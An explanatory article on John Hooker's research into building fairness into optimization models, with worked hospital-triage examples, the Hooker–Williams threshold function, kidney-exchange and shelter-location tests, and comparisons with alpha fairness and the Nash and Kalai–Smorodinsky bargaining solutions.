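# John Hooker on building fairness into optimization models

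## How a fairness principle becomes a mathematical objective

John Hooker is an emeritus professor of operations research at Carnegie Mellon University, where he also holds a chair in business ethics. The university's *John Hooker* page lists doctorates in philosophy and operations research. Operations research is the mathematical study of how to make the best use of limited resources. Its models usually maximize total benefit or minimize total cost, and Hooker works on models that also take account of who gets the benefit.

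In *Optimality conditions for distributive justice* (2010), John Hooker wrote two rival theories of justice as optimization problems. Hooker and Williams (2011) combined the two theories in one formula in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, published in *Management Science* in 2012. Hooker and his doctoral student Violet Chen revised the formula in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020). Published versions followed in 2020 and 2022, as Chen (2022) notes in her dissertation, *Fairness Methods in Optimization and Artificial Intelligence*. *A guide to formulating fairness in an optimization model* (Chen and Hooker, 2023) surveys the field. Hooker and his co-authors turned to AI decisions in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024). In 2025, Hooker published a book with Özgün Elçi and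 Peter Zhang, *The Structure of Fair Solutions*, as John Miller reported for Carnegie Mellon.

### A triage problem

An optimization model consists of some decisions, some limits on them, and a formula that scores every permitted combination of decisions. A computer looks for the combination with the highest score. Chen and Hooker (2021) give a medical example in the preprint of their survey, *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*. A hospital has n patients and a budget B. Treating patient i costs cᵢ. Without treatment the patient can expect aᵢ quality-adjusted life years (years of life, weighted by health), and treatment adds bᵢ more. The variable xᵢ equals 1 if the hospital treats patient i and 0 if it does not. The patient's utility, meaning the number that stands for how well off he or she is under the decision, is then

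uᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢxᵢ

and the budget requires that c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ B.

Chen and Hooker score the utilities with a social welfare function W(u₁, …, uₙ), which takes the whole list and returns a single number. The general problem is to maximize W subject to the model's limits. The modeller can also optimize for another goal, such as low cost, and make fairness one of the limits by requiring W to stay above a chosen floor.

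Modelers make many of the ethical choices before they choose the social welfare function W. In *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen and Hooker (2021) note that a bank's mortgage decisions might affect the applicants, the bank, its stockholders and the community at large, but they count only the applicants for simplicity. Counting different people or measuring utility differently can change the answer even if W stays the same.

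### Three criteria on one set of numbers

Suppose the hospital has $100,000 and three patients. Patient 1 can expect 1 healthy year, or 3 with a treatment that costs $60,000. Patient 2 can expect 4 years, or 7 with a treatment that costs $40,000. Patient 3 can expect 5 years, or 15 with a treatment that costs $60,000. The budget cannot cover treatment for both patients 1 and 3, which leaves six possible plans.

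| Patients treated | Cost | Healthy years of patients 1, 2, 3 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1, 4, 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | $60,000 | 3, 4, 5 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | $40,000 | 1, 7, 5 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | $60,000 | 1, 4, 15 | 20 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | $100,000 | 3, 7, 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | $100,000 | 1, 7, 15 | 23 | 1 |

The utilitarian criterion sets W equal to the sum of the utilities, regardless of who receives them. It selects patients 2 and 3, for a total of 23 years, and leaves patient 1 with one year.

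The maximin criterion sets W equal to the lowest utility. The highest attainable value is 3, which the hospital can reach by treating patient 1 alone or by treating patients 1 and 2. Maximin scores both plans equally, so the hospital could satisfy it while leaving $40,000 unspent and denying patient 2 three more years of life.

The leximax criterion breaks such ties by maximizing the lowest utility, then the second lowest, and so on. Sorted from lowest to highest, the utilities are 3, 4, 5 under one tied plan and 3, 5, 7 under the other, so leximax chooses the second plan, which selects patients 1 and 2.

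The version with a floor gives the same plan here, because 15 is the largest total possible when everyone gets at least 2 years. A limit on inequality works differently. In *Optimal solutions with bounded inequality*, Hooker, Elci and Zhang maximized total utility while limiting the spread of utilities. They found that the best solution has only two or three levels of utility, and that when there are three, people at the lowest level receive nothing.

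### Where maximin comes from

Maximin is the mathematical form of a principle that the philosopher John Rawls defended in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people who must agree on their society's institutions from behind a "veil of ignorance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they know general facts about subjects such as psychology and economics, but not who they will turn out to be. As Chen and Hooker summarize the argument, a rational person will not accept a policy that puts her at the bottom unless she would have been even worse off under any other. A fair policy therefore makes the lowest position as high as possible. Fixing that position and repeating the reasoning for each next-lowest position leads to leximax.

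Rawls applied the principle only to the design of social institutions, and only to "primary goods", the things that any rational person would want. Chen and Hooker acknowledge this but extend the principle to decisions such as a hospital budget, which Rawls's argument does not cover. They consider the extension plausible, particularly when it is combined with some concern for efficiency.

The economist John Harsanyi rejected the principle, arguing in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that no rational person would choose by maximin, behind a veil of ignorance or anywhere else. Someone who followed maximin would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one in New York, because the flight to Chicago might crash. Rawls had tried to answer this kind of objection a year earlier, in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974). He distinguished maximin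 as a standard of equity from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and offered reasons for the standard that do not rely on the rule.

Harsanyi had another objection, which that distinction does not answer. In his example, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi wrote that Rawls's principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, as the less fortunate of the two. In an optimization model, the result depends on what utility measures. If it counts only the years ahead, and whoever goes without the drug dies at once, then the lowest utility is zero either way and leximax gives the drug to the otherwise healthy patient. If it counts the whole life and the cancer patient is much younger, leximax gives the drug to the cancer patient, as Harsanyi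 said. The three-patient example has the same difficulty without the ambiguity, since maximin gives patient 1 two more years even though patient 3 loses ten.

### How much one person can cost

Chen and Hooker show how far this can go. Let a budget B be divisible at will, and let person i turn each unit of it into aᵢ units of utility. Maximin then gives everyone the same utility,

u₀ = B / (1/a₁ + … + 1/aₙ)

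and person k uses up u₀/aₖ of the budget. If person k has an incurable disease, aₖ is tiny and the share is huge. Take a budget of 100 and ten people, nine of whom get 1 unit of utility from each unit of money while the tenth gets 0.01. Everyone ends up with about 0.92. The tenth person absorbs about 92 of the 100 units, and total utility is 9.2, where a utilitarian would have reached 100 by spending everything on the other nine.

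A cap on spending per person makes matters worse under maximin, though it seems a natural remedy. If the tenth person can receive at most 10 units, that person's utility is 0.1, and maximin allows everyone else's utility to fall to 0.1 as well, leaving about 89 units of the budget unspent. Leximax avoids this because, after fixing the tenth person's utility, it raises the other nine to 10 each. Without the cap, however, leximax gives the same answer as maximin, and the tenth person still receives almost all of the budget.

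Rawls's maximin principle allows inequality where it helps the worst off, and in a 2010 paper Hooker asked when it does. In an earlier version of *Optimality Conditions for Distributive Justice*, person i starts with a share xᵢ of society's wealth and produces cᵢxᵢᵖ, where cᵢ measures productivity and a lower p means faster diminishing returns. A utilitarian divides the wealth so that one more unit would produce the same amount whoever received it. If there are two people, one twice as productive as the other, and p = ½, the more productive person gets 80% of the wealth. That share approaches two thirds as p falls towards zero, and at p = 1 the more productive person gets everything.

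For the Rawlsian case, Hooker assumed that people divide the total product in proportion to xᵢ^q, where q reflects how much they care about being rich. Giving more starting wealth to the productive person increases the total but reduces the other person's share of it. When q is small, that share hardly falls, so the worse-off person gains from the inequality. In the two-person example, an equal split can satisfy leximax only if q is at least 1/6. This implies that Rawlsian justice requires more equality when people care more about being rich, which Hooker called ironic.

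### What a computer can solve

One can list every plan for three patients, but fifty patients allow about a quadrillion combinations. A fairness criterion is therefore practical only if the resulting problem is a type that software handles well.

In a linear program, every formula is a weighted sum of the variables, and the variables may take fractional values. Solvers handle very large problems of this type quickly. Maximin can be written as a linear program even though a minimum is not a weighted sum. The modeller adds a variable w, requires w ≤ uᵢ for every person i, and maximizes w, which then equals the lowest utility. Leximax requires solving a series of such problems, each of which fixes one more person's utility, with extra work whenever people tie.

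A mixed integer linear program has the same kind of formulas, but some of its variables must be whole numbers. Triage is an example, because half an operation is of no use. Solvers save time by ruling out many plans at once. Suppose the budget in the example falls to $80,000 and the aim is the largest total. Treating patient 3 alone gives 20 years. Any plan that treats patient 2 gives at most 19.7 years, even if fractional treatments are allowed, so the solver can discard all of those plans without examining each one. This works well in practice, though difficult cases can take a very long time.

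A nonlinear program contains curved formulas. Alpha fairness, a family of functions in which a larger α gives more priority to the worse off, leads to one. Its curve bends in a direction that lets a solver stop when it reaches a point with no better neighbours, because that point is the best overall, provided that the variables are continuous and the limits are linear. Of the 19 formulations in the 2021 preprint, Chen and Hooker class eleven as linear, four as mixed integer linear and three as moderately difficult nonlinear problems. The remaining one combines curves that bend the wrong way with whole-number variables, and may be too hard to solve. This classification assumes that the rest of the problem is linear and continuous. Adding yes-or-no decisions turns a linear program into a mixed integer one, and can make a nonlinear program very hard to solve.

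### Two tests for a welfare function

Economists often judge a welfare function W by the Pigou–Dalton condition, which requires that a transfer of utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one never lower W, as long as the transfer is too small to reverse their order. Suppose four people have utilities 2, 4, 10 and 12, and 2 units move from the third person to the second. The utilities become 2, 6, 8 and 12. The sum and the minimum stay the same, so the utilitarian and maximin criteria both meet the condition in this case. Under leximax, the transfer is an improvement.

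The transfer narrows the gap between the second and third people, but it widens the gaps between the first and second and between the third and fourth. Partly for this reason, Alain Chateauneuf and Patrick Moyes proposed a weaker condition. It requires that W never fall when everyone at or above some level gives up an equal amount, everyone at or below a lower level receives an equal amount, and the order of the people stays the same. If the top two people in the example give up 1 unit each and the bottom two gain 1 each, the result is 3, 5, 9, 11, and no gap has widened. Chen and Hooker consider this condition arguably better suited to judging fairness, but they don't claim that every welfare function ought to satisfy either one.

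### The trouble with a weighted sum

Someone who wants both efficiency and fairness might simply add them:

W(u) = (1 − λ)(u₁ + … + uₙ) + λΦ(u)

Here Φ is a measure of fairness and λ, between 0 and 1, is its weight. Suppose Φ is the lowest utility in the example of the hospital with $100,000. Treating patients 2 and 3 scores 23(1 − λ) + λ, while treating patients 1 and 2 scores 15(1 − λ) + 3λ. The choice switches at λ = 0.8, where a year for the worst-off patient counts five times as much as a year for anyone else. So λ has an arithmetical meaning in this case, but the hospital has no way to tell whether five is the right number.

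Other measures don't allow even that interpretation. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality, runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, so Φ could be 1 minus the Gini coefficient. But the formula would then add Φ, a pure number, to a quantity of years. At λ = 0.975, the hospital treats patients 1 and 2. If the analyst records the same utilities in months, the total becomes 12 times larger while the Gini coefficient stays the same, and the hospital treats patients 2 and 3 instead. With utilities in years and λ = 0.98, the formula selects only patient 1, and the hospital withholds a treatment it can afford because the outcome is more equal without it.

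Some modellers have avoided choosing λ by multiplying total utility by a measure of equality. Ohad Eisenhandler and Michal Tzur scored each plan for a food bank by total utility times 1 minus the Gini coefficient. Chen and Hooker point out that this product is equivalent to a weighted sum with a different measure of equality and λ fixed at one half, and ask why one half should suit other problems.

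Hooker and Williams had also complained that when a multiple of the lowest utility is added to the total, nobody can justify or interpret a particular multiplier. They wanted a parameter in the same units as utility, so they chose a gap Δ at which the formula changes from one criterion to the other. For a hospital, Δ is measured in healthy years.

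## The Hooker–Williams threshold between helping the worst off and helping the most

The idea of a gap came from two health economists, Richard Cookson and Alan Williams (who is not Hooker's co-author, H. Paul Williams). In a handbook chapter called *Equity in Health* (2000), they considered how to divide health between two people. They suggested helping the worse-off person as long as the two are close, and maximizing the total once they are far apart. Hooker and Williams wrote this as a social welfare function:

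W(u₁, u₂) = 2·min(u₁, u₂) + Δ, if the gap between u₁ and u₂ is at most Δ

W(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂, otherwise

The 2 and the extra Δ make the two formulas agree when the gap is exactly Δ. If Δ is 3, for example, both formulas give 11 for the pair (4, 7).

Suppose a hospital can give two patients 5 healthy years each. With Δ = 3, that plan scores 13. A plan that gives them 4 and 8 years has a higher total but scores only 12. A plan that gives them 4 and 10 years scores 14, so the hospital would choose it over the equal split. In general, a plan with a gap wider than Δ beats an equal split only if it raises the total by more than Δ. For two people, Δ is therefore also the most total utility the hospital will give up for an equal split.

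Oddly, the rule gives priority to people who are slightly behind but not to people who are far behind. It ranks (5, 5) above (4, 8), which means taking three years from one person to give the other one year. But it also ranks (1, 10) above (2, 8), even though (2, 8) would give a much worse-off person another year and take only two from the other. Hooker and Williams had in mind a patient who is hard to treat, so that the last steps towards equality take a great deal from the other patient. A wide gap is a sign of such a large sacrifice in that case, but it need not be in others.

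### From two people to many

For n people, Hooker and Williams proposed

W(u) = (n − 1)Δ + Σ max(uᵢ − Δ, u_min)

where u_min is the lowest utility and the sum runs over everyone. Anyone within Δ of the lowest counts as if he or she had only u_min. Anyone further ahead counts as uᵢ − Δ, and the term (n − 1)Δ makes up for these deductions. If everyone except the worst-off person is more than Δ ahead, the formula reduces to the plain total. If t people, including the worst off, are within Δ of the lowest, a small rise in the lowest utility counts t times. The weight on the worst off therefore depends on how many people are badly off, and nobody has to choose it.

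In the example of the hospital with $100,000 and three patients, treating patients 2 and 3 leaves the three patients with 1, 7 and 15 healthy years, and treating patients 1 and 2 leaves them with 3, 7 and 5. The first plan scores higher when Δ is 5 (23 to 19), and the second scores higher when Δ is 10 (29 to 27). The choice switches at Δ = 8. But treating patient 1 alone, which gives 3, 4 and 5 years, also scores 29 when Δ is 10, so three more years for patient 2 don't raise the score.

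### The mixed integer model

The formula contains a minimum and a choice between two cases for each person, so it is not linear. Hooker and Williams turned it into a mixed integer linear program that maximizes z subject to

z ≤ (n − 1)Δ + v₁ + … + vₙ

uᵢ − Δ ≤ vᵢ ≤ uᵢ − Δδᵢ, for every person i

w ≤ vᵢ ≤ w + (M − Δ)δᵢ, for every person i

with uᵢ ≥ 0 and each δᵢ equal to 0 or 1. The variable vᵢ is person i's contribution to the score. When δᵢ = 0, the last line forces vᵢ to equal w, which can be no higher than the lowest utility. When δᵢ = 1, the middle line sets vᵢ to uᵢ − Δ. The constant M is the widest gap allowed between any two people. The function cannot be written in this form without such a cap, but a large M has no practical effect.

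The model needs only n yes-or-no variables, whereas a more direct formulation would need a number that grows exponentially with n. A solver rules out plans using upper limits on their scores, which it gets by allowing the variables to take fractional values. Hooker and Williams proved that the model is "sharp", meaning that these limits are as tight as linear constraints can make them. With two people, Δ = 3 and M = 10, the relaxed model allows the pair (4, 10) a score of up to 15.2, against a true score of 14, and no valid set of linear constraints could lower that limit. The proof covers only the welfare function, so the model may no longer be sharp once the modeller adds a budget.

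### The health study

Hooker and Williams tested the model on 33 groups of patients with a budget of £3 million. The treatments were pacemakers, hip and heart-valve replacements, heart bypass surgery, heart and kidney transplants, and kidney dialysis. Each group had one possible treatment, which went to everyone in it or to no one. They used a version of the formula that multiplies each group's term by its size. Most of the costs came from a single article in the *British Medical Journal* so that they would be comparable. Hooker and Williams chose the patients' prospects without treatment to illustrate one possible population, and cut the number of dialysis patients to a third of the American rate so that they would not dominate the example. They stress that the results are not policy recommendations.

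Bypass surgery cost £3,000 per patient, for patients who could expect 3.25 to 5.75 healthy years without it. Dialysis cost £5,000 to £111,000, for patients who could expect at most 1.2 healthy years without it. The table gives selected results.

| Δ, in healthy years | Bypass groups funded, of 9 | Dialysis groups funded, of 12 | Average healthy years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3.3 | 9 | 0 | 7.54 |
| 3.4–4.0 | 9 | 1 | 7.54 |
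| 5.02–5.55 | 9 | 4 | 7.36 |
| 5.59 | 8 | 5 | 7.20 |
| 5.60–13.1 | 2 | 11 | 7.06 |
| 13.2–14.2 | 2 | 12 | 7.03 |
| 15.5 and above (maximin) | 3 | 10 | 7.19 |

Pacemakers were worth funding at every value of Δ, as were hip and valve replacements for all but the mildest cases. Raising Δ from 5.59 to 5.60 years, a difference of less than four days, cut the number of people who got bypass surgery from 465 to 110.

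The jump follows from the study's data. Every bypass patient has 6 healthy years after surgery, and the worst-off dialysis group can reach at most 0.4, a difference of 5.6. Once Δ reaches that value, bypass patients count as having 0.4 years whether or not they have the operation, so surgery adds nothing to the score and the formula no longer gives a reason to fund it. The formula also gives no reason to fund the six dialysis groups that enter the plan at that point, since none of them would have more than 5.6 years even with treatment.

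This also bears on the rise in the average to 7.19 under maximin. Chen and Hooker write that the original tests broke ties in favour of the higher total, which would make the results more utilitarian again at large Δ, but the published figures don't fit that account. The plan for Δ between 3.4 and 4.0 already gives the worst-off group its 0.4 years, with an average of 7.54, so a maximin model with that tie-breaker would have chosen that plan or a better one. The results for large Δ therefore seem to be arbitrary choices among many plans with equal scores, and are weak evidence of how much fairness lowers the average.

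The computing results are better supported. The 33-group problem took a small fraction of a second to solve on a desktop computer. Hooker and Williams then made up to 100 copies of each group and increased the budget to match. With 330 groups, solving the problem took at most 1.2 seconds for any value of Δ. With 3,300 groups, the slowest case took 51 seconds, while the purely utilitarian and maximin versions took well under a second.

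### Choosing Δ

Hooker and Williams saw practical advantages in Δ besides its familiar units. Officials would need to agree on it only once, and the model would then apply the same policy to every budget. To help them choose, an analyst could work out the allocations for several values of Δ in typical cases and ask the people affected which they prefer, or which they object to least.

The health study suggests that choosing Δ is harder than it sounds. Hooker and Williams suggested that a politically acceptable Δ might lie between 5 and 6, because the most interest groups are close to gaining or losing their treatment in that range. But a tiny change in Δ also has the largest effect there. And although the units of Δ are clear, knowing them doesn't settle whether 4 years is fairer than 8. Hooker and Williams acknowledged this and said that finding a way to justify Δ on principle is an essential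 goal, and a task for philosophy as well as mathematics. They also raised the possibility of letting Δ vary with the level of utility.

### What the formula ignores

The ties in the health study come from the formula itself. With three people and Δ = 3, the distributions (0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 3) both score 6. Two people can gain three years each without changing the score because they are still within Δ of the person who has nothing.

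A transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one can even lower the score. The distribution (0, 1, 5) scores 8, but if the third person gives one unit to the second, the result is (0, 2, 4), which scores 7. The loss counts because the third person is more than Δ above the lowest, and the gain does not count because the second person is within Δ of it. The function therefore violates the Pigou–Dalton condition. A 2015 survey by Özlem Karsu and Alec Morton said that it satisfies the condition, but Chen and Hooker point out that this is true only for two people. They proved that the function does satisfy the weaker Chateauneuf–Moyes condition. For example, if the third person's unit is shared equally between the other two, the distribution becomes (0.5, 1.5, 4) and the score stays at 8.

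Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Combining Leximax Fairness and Efficiency in a Mathematical Programming Model*, argue that the problem is common in practice because there are often one or two people whom no plan can help much. Once the model has given them what little it can, differences among the other people within Δ of them do not affect the formula's value. Adding a tiny bonus for total utility would settle many of the ties and stop the hospital from withholding a treatment it can afford. It would not make the result fairer, since (0, 0, 3) and (0, 1.5, 1.5) have the same total.

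### A version for kidney exchange

One remedy is to replace maximin with leximax, which also takes account of people other than the worst off. McElfresh and Dickerson (2017), in *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange*, did this for kidney exchange programmes, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. "Highly sensitized" patients, whose blood reacts against most donor organs, have a median wait about three times as long as other patients. A programme that maximizes the number of transplants tends to pass them over. Earlier rules that favoured them could, in the worst case, sacrifice nearly all of the programme's total benefit.

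McElfresh and Dickerson put the highly sensitized patients first in a fixed order of priority. Let H be the total utility of that group and L the total for everyone else. A plan scores 2H if H and L are within Δ of each other, H + L − Δ if L is ahead by more than Δ, and H + L + Δ if H is ahead by more than Δ. If the best-scoring plans are within the threshold, the rule chooses the one with the highest H, breaking ties by the highest L. McElfresh and Dickerson proved that the loss in total utility is at most 2Δ, so a programme can limit the loss in advance.

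They tested the rule on data from 314 real exchanges run by the United Network for Organ Sharing between 2010 and 2016. With Δ at 10% of the highest possible total, the loss stayed within the guaranteed 20%. But the guarantee covers only the total, and when planned transplants were likely to fall through, the highly sensitized patients whom the rule is meant to help got nothing in the worst case.

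In their *Guide*, Chen and Hooker object that the version for three or more groups is discontinuous. With Δ = 3, it gives (0, 0, 3.01) a score of 0.01. If the second group gains a hundredth of a unit, the score falls to −2.98, because the formula subtracts Δ for every group that is ahead of the first, however slightly. Chen and Hooker had described the function as continuous a few months earlier. The objection does not apply to the kidney tests, which used only two groups. They also object that many problems have no obvious order of priority, and that leximax is used only at the end, to choose among plans that tie for the best score.

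### Settling one person at a time

Chen and Hooker's own remedy needs no order of priority. They maximize a series of functions, each of which settles the utility of one more person:

1. Maximize the Hooker–Williams function. Find the person with the lowest utility in the solution and fix that utility.
2. Maximize a second function that gives priority to the next-lowest person, while letting nobody fall below the level already fixed. Fix that person's utility too.
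3. Continue until the next-lowest person is more than Δ above the lowest. The function is then purely utilitarian, and its solution settles everyone who is left.

Write u₍₁₎ for the lowest utility, u₍₂₎ for the second lowest, and so on. Apart from a constant, the function for step k is

(n − k + 1)·min(u₍₁₎ + Δ, u₍ₖ₎) + Σ max(0, u₍ᵢ₎ − u₍₁₎ − Δ)

where the sum runs from the kth person to the nth. The first term gives the kth person a weight of n − k + 1, which shrinks as the procedure moves up from the bottom. The second adds whatever anyone has beyond the threshold. If Δ is 0, the method is utilitarian, and if Δ is very large, it is meant to give leximax.

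In the hospital example with Δ = 10, the first step leaves a tie between treating patient 1 alone and treating patients 1 and 2. Both plans fix patient 1 at 3 years. The second-lowest patient has 4 years if only patient 1 is treated and 5 if both are, so the second function scores the plans 8 and 10, and the hospital treats both patients. The method also corrects the failed transfer. With Δ = 3 and the lowest utility fixed at 0, the second function gives (0, 1, 5) a score of 4 and (0, 2, 4) a score of 5.

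Chen and Hooker ran the method on the same health data, and solving for each value of Δ almost always took less than half a second. Dialysis entered the plan at Δ = 0.3 instead of 3.4, and sicker dialysis patients generally came first, the reverse of the earlier order. By Δ = 3.4 the plan covered all twelve dialysis groups. It always included some bypass surgery for the most serious cases. Average healthy years fell much further than before, from 7.544 to 5.942 at the largest values of Δ, and pacemakers dropped out of the plan.

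Chen and Hooker take the larger fall as a sign that fairness now plays a larger part. That is true for small Δ, but the lowest figure exaggerates how much fairness lowers the average. At the published prices, the plan for the largest Δ spends only about £2.6 million of the £3 million. The rest would pay for transplants for 16 kidney patients with one healthy year left, and for 35 pacemakers that would add ten years each. The money is probably left over because of how the procedure handles ties. When several people share the lowest remaining utility, it fixes the utility of one of them, chosen arbitrarily, even if there is money to raise it later. Chen and Hooker suggest adding a tiny bonus for total utility at each step, which makes this less likely. With the bonus, the average at the largest Δ was 6.309.

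Their second test was about where to build shelters for natural disasters. There were 50 neighbourhoods and either 25 or 50 possible sites, and the model chose which shelters to open within a budget and which one each neighbourhood would use. Utility was the negative of the distance to the shelter. Chen and Hooker adapted the data from standard test problems about warehouses, so the neighbourhoods were not real places. No run took longer than 18 seconds.

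A few neighbourhoods were so far from every site that even a high priority barely helped them. Under the original function, the most distant one would have set the lowest utility, and the rest of the plan would have depended on total distance or on chance. The new method shortened the journey for several other remote neighbourhoods but left those close to a shelter somewhat worse off. The effect of Δ was uneven. In the problem with 50 sites, some disadvantaged neighbourhoods became worse off as Δ rose from 15 to 22, then recovered at higher values. In the other problem, plans for Δ between 23 and 30 were worse on average and less equitable than some plans with a higher Δ.

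Each function in the series satisfies the Chateauneuf–Moyes condition, but the procedure as a whole can still reject a fairer distribution. Chen and Hooker show this with an example in which there are four people, Δ = 5, and the only possible distributions are (1, 2, 8, 9), (2, 3, 7, 8) and (1, 2, 3, 12). Their scores under the first function are 24, 24 and 25, so the third distribution is selected and the lowest utility is fixed at 1. This rules out (2, 3, 7, 8). Maximizing the second function fixes the next utility at 2, and maximizing the third makes (1, 2, 8, 9) the final choice. But (2, 3, 7, 8) has the same total and gives each of the two worst-off people one more unit. It was ruled out because (1, 2, 3, 12) scored highest in the first step, even though the procedure later rejects (1, 2, 3, 12) as well.

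## Alpha fairness and the other criteria compared in the Guide

The Hooker–Williams function changes from one criterion to another at a fixed gap. Alpha fairness moves gradually from the utilitarian criterion towards maximin as a parameter α rises from zero:

W(u) = (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / (1 − α), if α is not 1

W(u) = log u₁ + … + log uₙ, if α = 1

When α = 0 the score is total utility, and when α is very large it depends almost entirely on the lowest utility. Jeonghoon Mo and Jean Walrand, not Hooker, proposed the formula in 2000 for communication networks, where engineers already used the case α = 1, known as proportional fairness, to share out bandwidth.

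In their *Guide*, Chen and Hooker interpret α through the rate at which one person's gain offsets another's loss. A small gain for person i offsets a loss to a better-off person j that is (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α times as large, where uᵢ and uⱼ are their utilities. If the utilities are 1 and 4, that loss is 2 times the gain when α = 0.5, 4 times when α = 1 and 16 times when α = 2. The rate falls as the gap closes. At α = 1, for example, (1, 4) and (2, 2) have the same score, so a gain of one full unit for the worse-off person offsets a loss of only 2 units.

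The earlier example of ten people and a budget of 100 shows how α affects the allocation. Under maximin, the tenth person, who gets only a hundredth as much utility from money as the others, receives about 92 units. Under alpha fairness, that person receives about 0.1 when α = 0.5, 10 when α = 1 and 53 when α = 2. Everyone receives the same amount when α = 1. People who get more utility from money receive more of it than others when α is below 1 and less when α is above 1.

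In the three-patient hospital, only two plans are in contention: treating patients 2 and 3, which gives the three patients 1, 7 and 15 healthy years, and treating patients 1 and 2, which gives them 3, 7 and 5. At α = 1, the score is the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, which ranks plans in the same order as the product of the utilities. Both products are 105, so the plans tie. A lower α favours the first plan and a higher α the second. Any patient's gain raises the score, so under alpha fairness the hospital never withholds a treatment it can afford. The choice also does not depend on whether the analyst counts years or months.

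### Arguments for α = 1

The mathematician John Nash gave the best-known argument for a particular α in 1950. He asked what two people would agree on if each had a fallback in case negotiations failed. His answer, the Nash bargaining solution, maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks. If both fallbacks are worth zero, this is alpha fairness with α = 1.

Nash derived the solution from four axioms:

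- No other available outcome is better for one person without being worse for the other.
- If the two people's positions are interchangeable, they get the same.
- Removing options that they would not have chosen does not change the outcome.
- Changing the unit or the zero point of either person's utility does not change the outcome.

Suppose two people share 10 units of money, and each unit gives the first person 1 unit of utility and the second person 4. Measuring the second person's utility in units four times as large makes their positions interchangeable, so each gets 5. In the original units, the utilities are (5, 20), which have the highest product of any possible split. The general proof rescales the utilities in the same way, then adds options to make the problem symmetrical and uses the third axiom to remove them.

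Hooker objected to the fourth axiom in 2013. If the outcome can't depend on the units of each person's utility, it can't depend on whether the second person gets four times as much from the money, or on which of the two is worse off. Yet judgements of fairness usually depend on such comparisons. In the published version of the *Guide*, Chen and Hooker survey derivations of this kind and take into account what each assumes about comparing people's utilities.

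A second defence describes how people bargain instead of relying on axioms. In Harsanyi's version, whoever would lose the smaller fraction of utility by giving in makes the next concession. Suppose the first person in the example proposes (8, 8) and the second proposes (4, 24). The first person would lose half of 8 by giving in and the second would lose two thirds of 24, so the first concedes. The person whose proposal has the lower product of utilities, here 64 against 96, always makes the concession, so the offers move towards (5, 20). Ariel Rubinstein and others reached the same solution from different bargaining procedures.

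Chen and Hooker reply that rational bargaining from an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair result. If two people divide 10 units of utility and both fall back on nothing, they get 5 each. If one can fall back on 6, that person gets 8 and the other gets 2. The fallback causes a different problem in the hospital example if the hospital multiplies the patients' gains from treatment instead of their total healthy years. The hospital can't afford to treat all three patients, so at least one always gains nothing and every plan scores zero.

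Tian Lan and colleagues derived the whole alpha family from axioms in 2010, but their derivation leaves the choice of α open. Chen and Hooker think such derivations may matter less in practice than the freedom to adjust α. They also see no meaning in α apart from its role in the formula, and consider Δ easier to interpret. They are right about the units, but officials could discuss an exchange rate between two patients just as well as a gap in healthy years.

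### When equality ties with extreme inequality

At α = 1, the distributions (4, 4), (2, 8), (1, 16) and (0.1, 160) all score the same, because each has a product of 16. Chen and Hooker regard this as an anomaly, since perfect equality scores no better than a distribution in which one person has arbitrarily more than the other.

A loss to the worse-off person can cancel any gain to the better-off person, however large, only when α is at least 1. Below 1, gains at the top can raise the score without limit, while a fall to zero at the bottom lowers it by only a finite amount. At α = 0.5, (4, 4) ties with (0, 16), and any distribution that gives the better-off person more than 16 scores higher. At α = 1, the logarithm falls without limit as utility nears zero, so a large enough loss at the bottom can cancel any gain at the top. Above 1, gains at the top can raise the score by only a limited amount,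 which a modest loss at the bottom can cancel. At α = 2, for example, (4, 4) ties with (2.5, 10) and with (2.1, 42).

The anomaly concerns the gap between people, not how badly off anyone is. At α = 2, the worse-off person in a tie with (4, 4) always has more than 2 units. At α = 0.5, where the objection doesn't apply, that person can have nothing. Chen and Hooker say that the issue arises in practice only under certain constraints. If there are 8 units of utility to share, (1, 16) is not available. The constraints would have to let one person gain a great deal while another loses little.

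### Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative to Nash's solution. The modeller first finds the highest utility each person could reach if nobody else mattered. The solution then gives everyone the same fraction β of their possible gain over the fallback, with β as large as possible.

One reason to prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to the Nash solution is how it responds to new options. Suppose two people can choose utilities of (0, 100), (75, 75), (100, 0) or any mixture of these, and both get zero if they don't agree. Both solutions select (75, 75). If (100, 70) becomes available, the Nash solution changes to that option and the second person loses 5 units, even though the new option improves what that person could get at every level of the first person's utility. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 77. Chen and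 Hooker are not convinced that avoiding such a loss is always an advantage, because a small loss for one person may allow a much larger gain for another.

The Guide considers Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining suitable for negotiations in which equal relative concessions seem fair, such as wage talks. Its counterexample is a health service with some patients who have a common cold and others who have chronic kidney failure. To illustrate, suppose health is scored from 0 to 100. The whole budget could raise a kidney patient from 20 to 60 or a cold patient from 90 to 100, and half the budget achieves half of either gain. Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining splits the money equally, which raises the kidney patient to 40 and the cold patient to 95. Even a utilitarian would spend it all on the kidney patient, who gains four times as much from each unit.

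The method has no parameter to correct this. It also violates the Pigou–Dalton and Chateauneuf–Moyes conditions, since a transfer towards equality can upset the required proportions. It handles yes-or-no decisions poorly too. In the three-patient hospital, each patient gets either all of the possible gain or none of it, and the budget can't cover all three. The only fraction of the possible gain that all three can receive is zero, so under the formula in the *Guide* the hospital would treat nobody.

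### The fairness threshold

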